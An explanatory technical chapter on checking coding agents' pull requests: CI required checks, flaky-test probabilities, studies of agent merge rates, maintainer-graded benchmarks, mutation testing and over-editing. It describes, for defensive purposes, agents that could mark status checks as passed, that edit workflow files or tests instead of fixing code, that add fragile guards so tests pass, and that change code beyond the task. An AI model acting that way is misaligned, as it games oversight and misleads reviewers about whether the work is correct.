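Stripe stops at two CI rounds because each run uses tokens, computing power and time, and further rounds bring diminishing returns. The diminishing returns are the more important reason. Suppose 60 of 100 changes pass the first round and the agent repairs half of the other 40 before the second. The second round then takes 40 runs to get 20 more changes to pass, or two runs per change. If the agent could also repair half of the remaining 20, a third round would take two runs per change again and be just as worthwhile. If the remaining faults are harder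 and the agent repairs only 10% of them, the third round takes 20 runs to get two more changes to pass. Stripe hasn't published its repair rates, so a team choosing its own cap needs to record how many additional changes pass in each round.

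## Remote checks that must pass before merging

A required check reruns the tests on the project's own servers, so the merge doesn't depend on the agent's report of its local results.

### From the push to the merge box

GitHub calls its own CI service GitHub Actions. A team writes a workflow, which is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the commands in each job. The booking project could use this one, adapted from a sample in GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*:

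```
name: ci
on: pull_request
jobs:
  fast:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm run build
      - run: npx tsc --noEmit
      - run: npm run test:unit
  system:
    needs: fast            # start only after "fast" has passed
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm run build
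      - run: npm run smoke
      - run: npm run test:integration
```

The real file would also have to start a test database. When the agent pushes its fix for issue 142 and opens a pull request, the following happens:

1. GitHub creates a check suite for the last commit. According to GitHub's *Using the REST API to interact with checks*, a check suite collects the results that one app reports.
2. GitHub Actions starts a fresh virtual machine for the `fast` job. The machine has none of the packages, settings or leftover files from the agent's workspace.
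3. The machine downloads the code and runs the commands in order. If a command ends with an exit code other than 0, the job stops and fails.
4. GitHub attaches the result to that exact commit, under the job's name.
5. If `fast` passed, a second fresh machine runs the `system` job.
6. GitHub looks up each required name on the latest commit. If a result is missing or negative, it blocks the merge.

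If the agent pushes another edit after both jobs have passed, the new commit starts with no results and both jobs run again, so required checks, unlike local ones, can't combine passes from different versions of the code. GitHub can also run the jobs on a trial merge of the branch with main, and if the trial merge has a result, that is the one that must be positive.

GitHub identifies required checks by name, so if two workflows both contain a job called `fast`, the results are ambiguous and can block the merge. If someone renames a required job, GitHub keeps waiting for the old name. A required check must also have passed in the repository within the past seven days, so the booking project should run its new workflow on a pull request before making the jobs required.

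### Why the slower tests belong here

The booking project's integration tests take five minutes. An agent might run its local checks a dozen times while it works, but CI runs only once per push, so a slow test causes much less delay there. CI can also provide things the agent's workspace lacks or shouldn't have, such as access to an external email service or the time zone of the real servers.

Smoke tests depend even more on realistic settings. A smoke test that supplies its own settings can't reveal, even in CI, that the real service lacks the new date-order setting. GitHub can require a successful deployment to a chosen environment before a merge. The booking project could use this rule to start each branch on a test copy of the service with the same configuration as the real one.

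When a remote test fails, the result can go straight to an agent. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google system that responds when pre-submission tests fail. It analyses the change, writes a fix, runs the fix through safety filters and shows it to the developer, who decides whether to apply it. Stripe's minions, by contrast, push their fixes themselves and get one more CI run.

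### Who may report a result

Anyone with write permission can set the state of any status check in the repository, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, so by default a passing result can come from somewhere other than the project's CI. This lets outside testing services report their results, but it also lets an agent whose account has write access mark a check as passed.

An administrator can close this gap by choosing which app must report the result. GitHub then blocks the merge if the result comes from any other source. In the booking project, the administrator would choose GitHub Actions for both jobs.

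That setting establishes which service sent the result, but not which commands the service ran. The workflow file is part of the repository, so a pull request can change it along with the code, and a job with no tests still passes. An organisation can avoid this by keeping the workflow in a separate repository and requiring it through an organisation-wide ruleset. GitHub then ignores any filters in the file and runs the workflow on every pull request the ruleset covers. An agent without write access to the separate repository can't change the workflow, but it may still be able to change the tests the workflow runs.

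### What happens when a job doesn't run

Projects often skip jobs to save time, for example when a change affects only the documentation. Whether a skipped job blocks the merge depends on how the project skipped it:

| What happened | Result on GitHub | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| A filter or a commit message skipped the whole workflow | Pending | Blocked |
| A condition skipped one job | Success | Allowed |
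| GitHub skipped a job because an earlier job had failed | Skipped, which counts as a success | Possibly allowed |

The last row affects the booking project, which has to require both `fast` and `system`. `system` starts only after `fast` has passed, so if the unit tests fail, GitHub skips `system`. If `system` is the only required job, skipping it may satisfy the requirement. GitHub recommends the condition `always()`, which makes the later job run anyway, but `system` still reports only on its own tests.

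If the booking project uses a workflow filter to run its required checks only when source files change, a pull request that only corrects the README stays blocked because the checks never report a result. The team could move the condition from the workflow to the individual jobs, so that skipped jobs report success. But a mistake in a job's condition lets untested code through, while a mistake in a workflow filter only blocks a harmless change.

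The CI company CircleCI had planned to report skipped jobs as successes too. It announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would instead report nothing to GitHub, so that a required check has to run and pass.

### CI that waits for a person

CI runs the agent's code, and workflows can hold secrets, such as a deployment password or a token that can write to the repository. Faulty or manipulated code could expose the password or misuse the token before anyone reads the diff.

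For this reason, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes to one, the workflows don't run until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises inspecting the changes first, especially any edits in the folder that contains the workflow files. According to GitHub, the approval also prevents one automation from triggering another in a chain.

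Waiting for someone to approve Copilot's Actions workflows slows the work down. If nobody approves them before Copilot's session ends, the test results arrive too late for that session, and someone has to ask Copilot to fix any failures. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets administrators turn off the approval requirement, which stayed on by default. GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

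The setting applies to the whole repository, so even one workflow with a deployment password makes it risky. Before letting tests start automatically, the booking project's maintainers should make sure that no workflow triggered by a pull request holds secrets or can write to the repository. Deployment to the real service can run after the merge, when the code has passed review.

Pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows don't trigger CI by default either, but for a different reason. The job that opens them uses the built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN` credential, and GitHub doesn't start workflows for most events caused by that credential. Otherwise, a workflow that responds to every push with another push could keep restarting itself.

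Until June 2026, pull requests from GitHub's automation account couldn't run CI, and GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) acknowledges that people could merge them untested by accident. GitHub now prepares the runs and holds them until a person with write access approves. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, this happens when an automation opens, updates or reopens a pull request. A workflow that responds only to pushes still doesn't start. GitHub's list of common questions about Agentic Workflows doesn't mention the approval step and still says that CI won't trigger, which is true in that nothing starts by itself.

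To start CI automatically, a team can give the tool a separate access token. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that the tool uses this token to push an extra, empty commit, which triggers the workflows as usual. The team can also use the token for every operation on the pull request, but that gives the tool broader permissions.

Whichever option a team chooses, it should make the checks required, so that GitHub won't merge a pull request whose CI never ran. If the checks are optional, that pull request can still be merged, and a reviewer can easily mistake the absence of failures for a pass.

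### How often agents' changes fail

The studies that relate CI results to merging describe agents from 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents had opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them. The researchers also counted the failed checks on the last commit of each pull request.

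Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, in a model that also included the size of the change and the amount of review. If a pull request with no failed checks has a 71.5% chance of merging, a similar one with one failure has about a 68% chance, and one with three has about 61%. A failed required check normally blocks merging, so many of these failures were probably in optional checks, or maintainers overrode them. The failures may also have been a sign of other problems that made maintainers less willing to merge.

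The researchers then sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which they could still open, to find the main reason for each rejection. CI or test failures were the main reason in 99 cases (17.6%). Another 228 had received no meaningful attention from a person, and 142 duplicated other work. Excluding the unreviewed ones, CI and test failures explain about 30% of the rejections. The true share could be higher, since some maintainers may have ignored a pull request because its checks had failed.

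Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at the 8,106 bug fixes in the same dataset. Maintainers had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% and left the rest open. In a sample of 326 closed fixes, the main reason was:

- another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%)
- tests failed (18.1%)
- the fix was wrong or incomplete (15.3%)
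- deployment failed (3.1%)
- the build failed (2.1%)

Test failures accounted for more than eight times as many closures as build failures did, so requiring only a successful build would have stopped few of these fixes. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 test failures. Test failures were the main reason for 55% of Codex's closures but only 4% of Copilot's.

These percentages depend on how researchers sort the cases. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) used the same dataset and attributed 21 of 306 rejected fixes (6.9%) to builds that kept failing. Because the three studies share a dataset, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies using separate data.

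Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, measured the CI runs themselves. They collected 61,837 runs from December 2024 to July 2025, also from projects in this dataset. The table sets their results beside the merge rates from Ehsani and colleagues:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | CI runs | Successful CI runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
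| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 180 | 94.4% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 3,031 | 72.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 37 | 64.9% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 43,852 | 77.4% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 14,179 | 93.3% |

Copilot had one of the highest success rates in CI but the lowest merge rate. Passing the checks is not enough to get a change merged, and it doesn't establish that the code is good. Part of the gap comes from slow decisions, since 21.8% of Copilot's bug fixes were still open when Alam and colleagues counted them. Copilot's CI success rate may also be too high, because by default a person had to approve its runs and may have ignored the worst pull requests. Codex and Claude Code had too few runs for their figures to be useful.

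Shah and colleagues also found that CI succeeded less often in projects with more agent pull requests (a correlation of −0.34). They suggest that more agent activity may make CI less reliable. Another possible explanation is that busy projects have larger test suites, so each change faces more tests that could fail.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests made with agents and 95,759 made without them, in 391 Java projects. It covers only merged work, so it can't show how many changes the checks stopped. The median time to merge was 36 minutes for pull requests made with agents and 9.7 hours for the rest. Most of the projects are small, so many of these merges were probably developers accepting their own agents' output. Even so, 36 minutes leaves little time for a careful review, and such projects depend heavily on whatever automated checks they have.

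Agents have improved a great deal since 2025 and do far more of the work. GitHub reported more than 17 million agent pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). At that rate, it takes less than an hour and a half for agents to open as many pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues studied. GitHub keeps check results for 400 days before archiving them, so a team can use them to calculate a current failure rate for its own agents.

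### The arithmetic of flaky tests

Some CI checks fail for reasons unrelated to the change. Suppose a project requires 20 checks, and each one fails on 0.5% of good changes because of a slow network or a badly timed test. If these failures are independent, all 20 checks pass with probability 0.995<sup>20</sup> = 0.905, so the project blocks about 9.5% of its good changes. To block less than 1%, the project would need each check to fail falsely no more than about once in 2,000 runs.

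Teams usually respond by running the failed check again. Two false failures in a row are very rare, so this gets nearly all the good changes through. Unfortunately, it also helps changes with real faults that show up only some of the time. Suppose the agent's date fix reads a booking back without waiting for the database to finish saving it. In 30% of runs the database is too slow and the integration test fails. A single run misses this fault 70% of the time. If the project runs the test up to three times and accepts any pass, the fault gets through unless all three runs fail. The probability that it gets through is

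1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup> = 97.3%.

Other rules strike a different balance:

| Rule for each check | Good changes blocked | Faulty changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.5% | 70.0% |
| Any pass in three runs | under 0.001% | 97.3% |
| At least two passes in three | 0.15% | 78.4% |
| Three passes in three | 26.0% | 34.3% |

(The last column assumes that only one check can detect the fault and ignores false failures in the other 19.)

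No rule in the table does well at both catching faults and letting good changes through. Requiring more passes catches more faults, but with these numbers, catching this one at least 95% of the time would take nine passes in a row, and that rule would block most good changes. Making the tests more reliable improves both columns because the team needs fewer reruns.

A new push has the same effect as a rerun, since CI starts again on the new commit. If an agent gets two CI rounds, as at Stripe, and its repair doesn't affect the real fault, the fault gets past CI 91% of the time.

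A failure followed by a pass is also stronger evidence of a real fault than it seems. Suppose only 2% of changes contain a fault like the one in the date fix, and the other 98% are good. A faulty change fails and then passes with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while for a good change the probability is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005. Among the changes that show this pattern, the share with a real fault is

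(0.02 × 0.21) / (0.02 × 0.21 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 46%.

Somebody should therefore read the error message before dismissing the first failure as bad luck.

Flakiness is common in real projects. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 52,610 builds that had been run more than once. The outcome changed between runs in 67.73% of them, though this rate doesn't apply to builds in general, because people mostly rerun the ones they already suspect. Of the 1,960 projects, 1,005 had at least one flaky build. Of the flaky builds, 10,406 needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an older figure from Google, where flakiness caused 84% of the cases in which a passing test began to fail after a change was submitted.

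Google's share is much higher than the invented example implies, so the right policy depends on a project's own mix of faults and flaky tests. The tool DeFlaker, which *Cross-Project Flakiness* also describes, marks a failure as probably flaky if the test didn't run any of the changed code. The booking project could rerun those tests automatically and send the other failures back to the agent with the error message.

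Checks on a pull request can't reliably find rare faults. The chance of seeing a fault at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance that it shows in one run. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that if p is one in 10,000, even a thousand runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing the fault. It recommends a few reruns for each commit, more overnight, and the most before a release.

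Rerunning doesn't help when a failure is consistent but the change didn't cause it. For example, an outside service that the tests use may have changed its address. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes these unrelated failures from flaky ones and notes that they can affect the decision to merge. As with local tests, the agent can do a baseline run of the check on the version of main from which the branch started. If the check fails there too, the agent should report the problem and not try to fix it.

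## What passing tests do and do not prove

A test can reject a faulty change only if it runs the faulty code, uses an input for which the fault matters, and checks the result that comes out wrong. Suppose the agent fixes issue 142 by swapping the first two numbers and passing the text to the old parser. "03/04/2026" is now read as 3 April, so the test passes. But if a user mistypes "31/02/2026", the parser receives 31 February, which Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript on the server) turns into 3 March without raising an error. No test uses an impossible date, so all six checks pass even though the booking is still made for a date the user didn't enter.

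A project's existing tests are especially weak evidence that a bug is gone, since they also passed while the bug was there. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an experiment at Northwestern University with 112 real security bugs. The researchers checked whether an agent's patch stopped the crash, then ran the tests that the project's developers had added alongside the real fix. The newest Claude model in the experiment stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the developers' tests for only about 61% of the bugs. For a bug in PHP, one patch raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle, yet all of PHP's existing tests passed.

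Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, saw the same pattern with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models often added a fragile guard that made the tests pass but left the underlying flaw in place. The study covered only six vulnerabilities, chosen for their complexity, so the low success rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary bug fixes.

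### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a task as solved if the tests pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. In March 2026 METR published results from a larger experiment based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

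Four active maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection is partly a matter of taste. To allow for this, the researchers divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

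The researchers then compared the share of attempts that passed the tests with the share that maintainers would merge, counting every patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average the gap was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. If T is the share that passed and M the share that maintainers would merge, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives M ≈ 23 and T ≈ 58. So out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. The researchers' own summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

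The tests wrongly failed patches far less often than they wrongly passed them. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. In this experiment, a failure was strong evidence that a patch was bad, but a pass was rather weak evidence that it was good. People had already screened the benchmark's tests to remove ones that reject valid fixes. Failures are less reliable in a project with flaky tests.

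The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More tests could have caught the bugs and breakages, but not the poor style. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches with functional faults. Claude Opus 4's pass rate barely differed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its faulty patches had only code quality problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

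The study's biggest limitation is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The human patches were the merged versions, many of them presumably revised at a reviewer's request. The study therefore compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work, and an agent that could respond to comments might close much of the gap. The maintainers also worked on old issues and without CI. In the agents' favour, the researchers told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, for which many projects would send a patch back.

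All five models are now at least a year old. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year. But when the researchers kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it is not evidence of a trend in either direction.

### FrontierCode

In June 2026, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to turn what maintainers want into criteria a computer can grade. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks from 36 repositories they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines, and must work out the rest from the code.

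The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. Each criterion has its own kind of check:

| What the maintainers want | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The code does what the task asks | Runs the maintainers' tests, which the agent hasn't seen |
| The project still builds and nothing else breaks | Runs the project's commands and looks at the exit codes |
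| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| The change stays within the task | Compares the diff with set limits |
| The code follows the project's conventions | A language model reviews the diff |

A fixed test can reject a good solution because the agent chose a different function name. For open-ended tasks, FrontierCode therefore has a language model adapt the tests to the agent's naming before they run.

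A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, as a share of the total weight. If an agent tries a task five times, and three attempts clear every blocker and each meet criteria worth 80% of the weight while the other two fail a blocker, its average score is 3 × 0.8 / 5 = 48%, although 60% of its attempts were mergeable. The average score cannot exceed the share of attempts that clear the blockers, and it is usually lower.

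In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%.

One of the tasks shows how a solution can behave correctly and still fail. A C++ project wanted a single function to print all the program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. If somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. A maintainer had made this a blocker. No test of the program's current output could have caught it, because the user sees the same text either way.

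Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version in October, with 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that the prompt leaves out but a careful developer would infer. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. In the booking project, the cancellation page might have its own copy of the date parser. An agent that fixes only the booking form would then pass every test of that form but leave the bug on the cancellation page.

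At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.0 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's figures in Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. Given how the score works, at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have cleared every blocker, and the share may be much higher. These scores can't be compared with the ones from June because the tasks and criteria have changed too much.

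A human contributor might not do much better. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits frequently found edge cases the merged code had missed. The benchmark can therefore be stricter than the projects were with their own contributors. Cognition also sells a coding agent. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the blockers are reasonable.

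### Running the new tests on the old code

FrontierCode's maintainers write their own tests, but in everyday work the agent often writes both the fix and the tests for it. Those tests can share the agent's misunderstanding of the issue, or be too weak to detect anything. Suppose the agent adds this one for issue 142:

```
test("reads the day first", () => {
  expect(parseDate("05/05/2026")).toEqual(new Date(2026, 4, 5));
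});
```

JavaScript counts months from zero, so month 4 is May. The test has a sensible name and passes, but it also passed before the fix, because 5 May is the same date whether the day or the month comes first. This is true of twelve dates a year, and a reviewer skimming the diff could easily miss it.

A project can catch this by running the new tests on the old code, where at least one of them should fail. For issue 142 the commands would be:

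```
git switch --detach $(git merge-base main agent/142-fix-date)
git checkout agent/142-fix-date -- tests/dates.test.ts
npm ci
npm run test:unit -- tests/dates.test.ts     # must fail
```

The first line goes back to the commit where the branch split from main. The second copies in only the new test file, leaving the old parser in place. The project then compares the result with the result on the agent's branch:

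| Old code | New code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects the change |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't detect the bug, though it may protect something else |
| Fails | Fails | The fix is incomplete or the test is wrong |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something |

Benchmarks use the same comparison to select their tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* calls tests that must go from failing to passing "fail-to-pass" and tests that must keep passing "pass-to-pass", and an agent has to satisfy both. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a benchmark built from 65 of the company's own merged pull requests, where each task has to pass with the real fix and fail without it.

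A person or a script still has to check why the test failed. If the agent has renamed the parser, its tests will fail on the old code because the new name doesn't exist there. A failure is useful when it shows the bug itself, such as the old code returning 4 March where the test expected 3 April. For a new feature, every test fails on the old code because the feature is missing, so the check is much less useful. A refactoring should have no such test, since its purpose is to leave the behaviour unchanged. A team that makes this a required check should therefore apply it only to bug fixes.

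### Planting small bugs

If a test fails on the old code, that shows it can detect one particular bug. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect other bugs. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as turning "greater than" into "greater than or equal to", and runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the bug. The tool restores the code, repeats the process with other changes, and reports the share of planted bugs that the tests caught.

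Suppose the agent had written the date parser by hand:

```
function parseDate(text: string): Date | null {
  const [day, month, year] = text.split("/").map(Number);
  if (month < 1 || month > 12) return null;
  if (day < 1 || day > daysInMonth(month, year)) return null;
  return new Date(year, month - 1, day);
}
```

A tool could plant these seven bugs, one at a time:

| Planted bug | Effect | Date that would catch it |
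|---|---|---|
| `month - 1` becomes `month + 1` | Dates move two months later | 03/04/2026 |
| `month > 12` becomes `month >= 12` | Rejects December | 31/12/2026 |
| `day > daysInMonth` becomes `day >= daysInMonth` | Rejects the last day of a month | 31/12/2026 |
| `month < 1` becomes `month <= 1` | Rejects January | 01/01/2026 |
| `day < 1` becomes `day <= 1` | Rejects the first day of a month | 01/01/2026 |
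| "Or" becomes "and" in the month check | Accepts month 13 | 10/13/2026 |
| "Or" becomes "and" in the day check | Accepts 31 February | 31/02/2026 |

A single test of 03/04/2026 runs every line of the function, so a coverage report would show 100%, but the test catches only one of the seven bugs. With tests added for the other four dates in the table, the suite catches all seven.

Tests can't catch some planted bugs because they don't change how the code behaves. For example, if `month` is a whole number, `month >= 13` is equivalent to `month > 12`. No program can identify all such cases, so a project shouldn't require a score of 100%. It can ask the agent to look at each planted bug the tests missed and either add a test or explain why no test could catch it.

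The main drawback of planting bugs is the time it takes to test them. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted 60,780 bugs around the changes in 145 merged pull requests, or about 419 per pull request. At 30 seconds per run, testing 419 bugs with the booking project's unit tests would take about three and a half hours. The researchers saved time by planting bugs only in functions that the pull request had changed and in closely related ones, and by running only the tests that use the function in question. A project can do the same, or run the tool overnight.

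The pull requests came from three popular Python libraries. The projects' own tests caught 58.6% of the usable planted bugs in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. To exclude bugs that don't change the code's behavior, the researchers gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that detected each bug the projects' tests had missed. By this measure, the projects' tests missed a detectable bug in at least 17% of cases in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas. These figures are worse than a typical pull request would produce, because the researchers chose changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover. Still, all three projects are mature and widely used, and their test suites would have passed with any of the missed bugs in the code.

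### Tests that lock in a bug

A high mutation score doesn't show that the expected results are right. If the agent misreads "03/04/2026" as 4 March, it can write a strict test that requires that date, and the test will catch planted bugs as well as a correct one would.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each detectable bug that a project's tests had missed, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write a test for the changed lines. The model saw the code from before the pull request, the new code with the planted bug, and the diff between them. It had up to six turns to get the test to pass. The researchers then ran each test on the code with and without the bug:

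| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only with the bug (locks it in) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only without the bug (reveals it) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests that revealed the bug were the ones still failing when the model ran out of turns. A normal test generator would have discarded them because it keeps only tests that pass on the current code. Of the tests it would have kept, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas treated the buggy behavior as correct, and the rest couldn't detect the bug. An agent that edits its tests until they pass applies the same filter.

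In one SciPy example, the planted bug reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function normally raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the function raises that error.

Running these tests on the old code would hardly have helped to catch the ones that expect buggy behaviour. The researchers tried this and found that the old code had the same bug in only 0.2% of the cases they could compare. The pull request almost always introduced the bug, so a test written to expect it fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a correct test of the change would.

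Such tests also tend to persist. The researchers followed them through up to 49 later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still passed only when the bug was present at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the code. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36.3% of the locked-in bugs in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

A test that expects the wrong result causes damage when somebody fixes the bug. Suppose the booking project has merged a test that wrongly expects 4 March. A developer later corrects the parser, the test fails, and CI blocks the correction. If an agent then has to fix the failed check, the quickest way to make it pass is to put the bug back.

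The planted bugs were artificial, and many that the tests caught were obvious ones a developer would be unlikely to make. A stronger model might also notice more of them. An agent working on issue 142 also has the advantage of the user's report of what should have happened. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives an example in which a model given only the code wrote a test that asserted the wrong behaviour, but wrote one that detected the bug when a description of the function was added. But a description may not be enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined only hard-to-detect faults in code written by models. Even with explicit descriptions and inputs that triggered the faults, the corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of them.

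*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reached a more favourable result. It gave a model relevant material from the project and found that the model's tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python code, while the existing human tests detected 17.2%. The comparison is probably biased against the human tests, because bugs they catch are usually fixed too early to enter a collection of historical bugs. The result still suggests that generated tests are worth adding to a project's own, but it is dangerous to treat them as proof that the new code is right.

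The order in which an agent writes code and tests seems to matter too. In an earlier experiment that Charoosaei and colleagues cite, tests that a model derived from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. An agent could avoid this by writing its tests from the issue before it changes the code, but an instruction to do so, with nothing else, led Alonso and colleagues' agent to break more existing tests.

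Expected results are safer when they come from somewhere other than the new code. A reviewer who has five minutes for issue 142 should spend some of them checking each date in the tests against the user's report. This takes much less time than reading the parser, and it catches the misunderstanding that no automated check can detect.

Agents sometimes change a test instead of fixing the code, so the tests required for merging should include some that the agent can't edit. For issue 142, CI could replace the branch's version of the test with the one a developer committed to main in advance, then run it. FrontierCode similarly adds the maintainers' tests to the repository only when it grades the result.

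## How much agents change beyond the task

An agent can fix the date bug, pass all six checks and still submit a poor pull request because it also rewrote working code. Researchers call this over-editing, which means changing more than the task needs. Rule 4 in the booking project's rules file is meant to prevent it.

### What an unrelated change costs

Suppose the pull request for issue 142 contains the date fix and a rewrite of the function that sends confirmation emails. The reviewer has to read the email code as carefully as the date code, since a mistake in either would reach customers. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of open-source patches in which reviewers objected to large patches more because of the higher risk of unnecessary changes than because of their size.

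The reviewer approves, and a week later customers stop getting their confirmations. The quickest repair would be `git revert`, which adds a commit that undoes an earlier one, but that would also bring back the date bug. Someone has to separate the two changes by hand while no emails are going out.

Unrelated edits also make the project's history misleading. The commit message reads "Fix date parsing (#142)", so a developer who wants to know why the email function changed finds an explanation about dates. This problem is much older than coding agents, and *The impact of tangled code changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) examined it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that mixing unrelated changes distorts data on defects. Someone who counts bugs by the files that bug fixes touched would wrongly record one in the email file.

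### Reverting each block and rerunning the tests

The length of a patch is a poor measure of over-editing, because the extra lines may be useful tests. Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, instead checked whether a patch still works when parts of it are missing. Their method has five steps:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original code, and confirm that the result matches the final patch.
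2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file. Two runs with no more than one unchanged line between them count as one block, and so does a whole new file.
3. Sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
4. Restore one block to its original state and run the task's tests. If a test fails, the block was needed. If they all pass, it was unneeded. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.
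5. Find the point in the session at which the agent wrote each unneeded block.

The share of needed blocks in a patch with N blocks is

(n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>N</sub>) / N,

where n<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the tests fail without block i and 0 if they still pass. The main results use only code blocks. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study, replaces the test files before grading, so removing an agent's test usually can't change the outcome.

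The researchers illustrate this with a small invented case. A function called `parse_date` raises an error when it receives empty text, but it should return nothing. The agent's patch has four blocks:

| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the type of the input | Pass | Unneeded |
| Returns nothing for empty text | Fail | Needed |
| Renames a local variable | Pass | Unneeded |
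| Writes a debugging message to the log | Pass | Unneeded |

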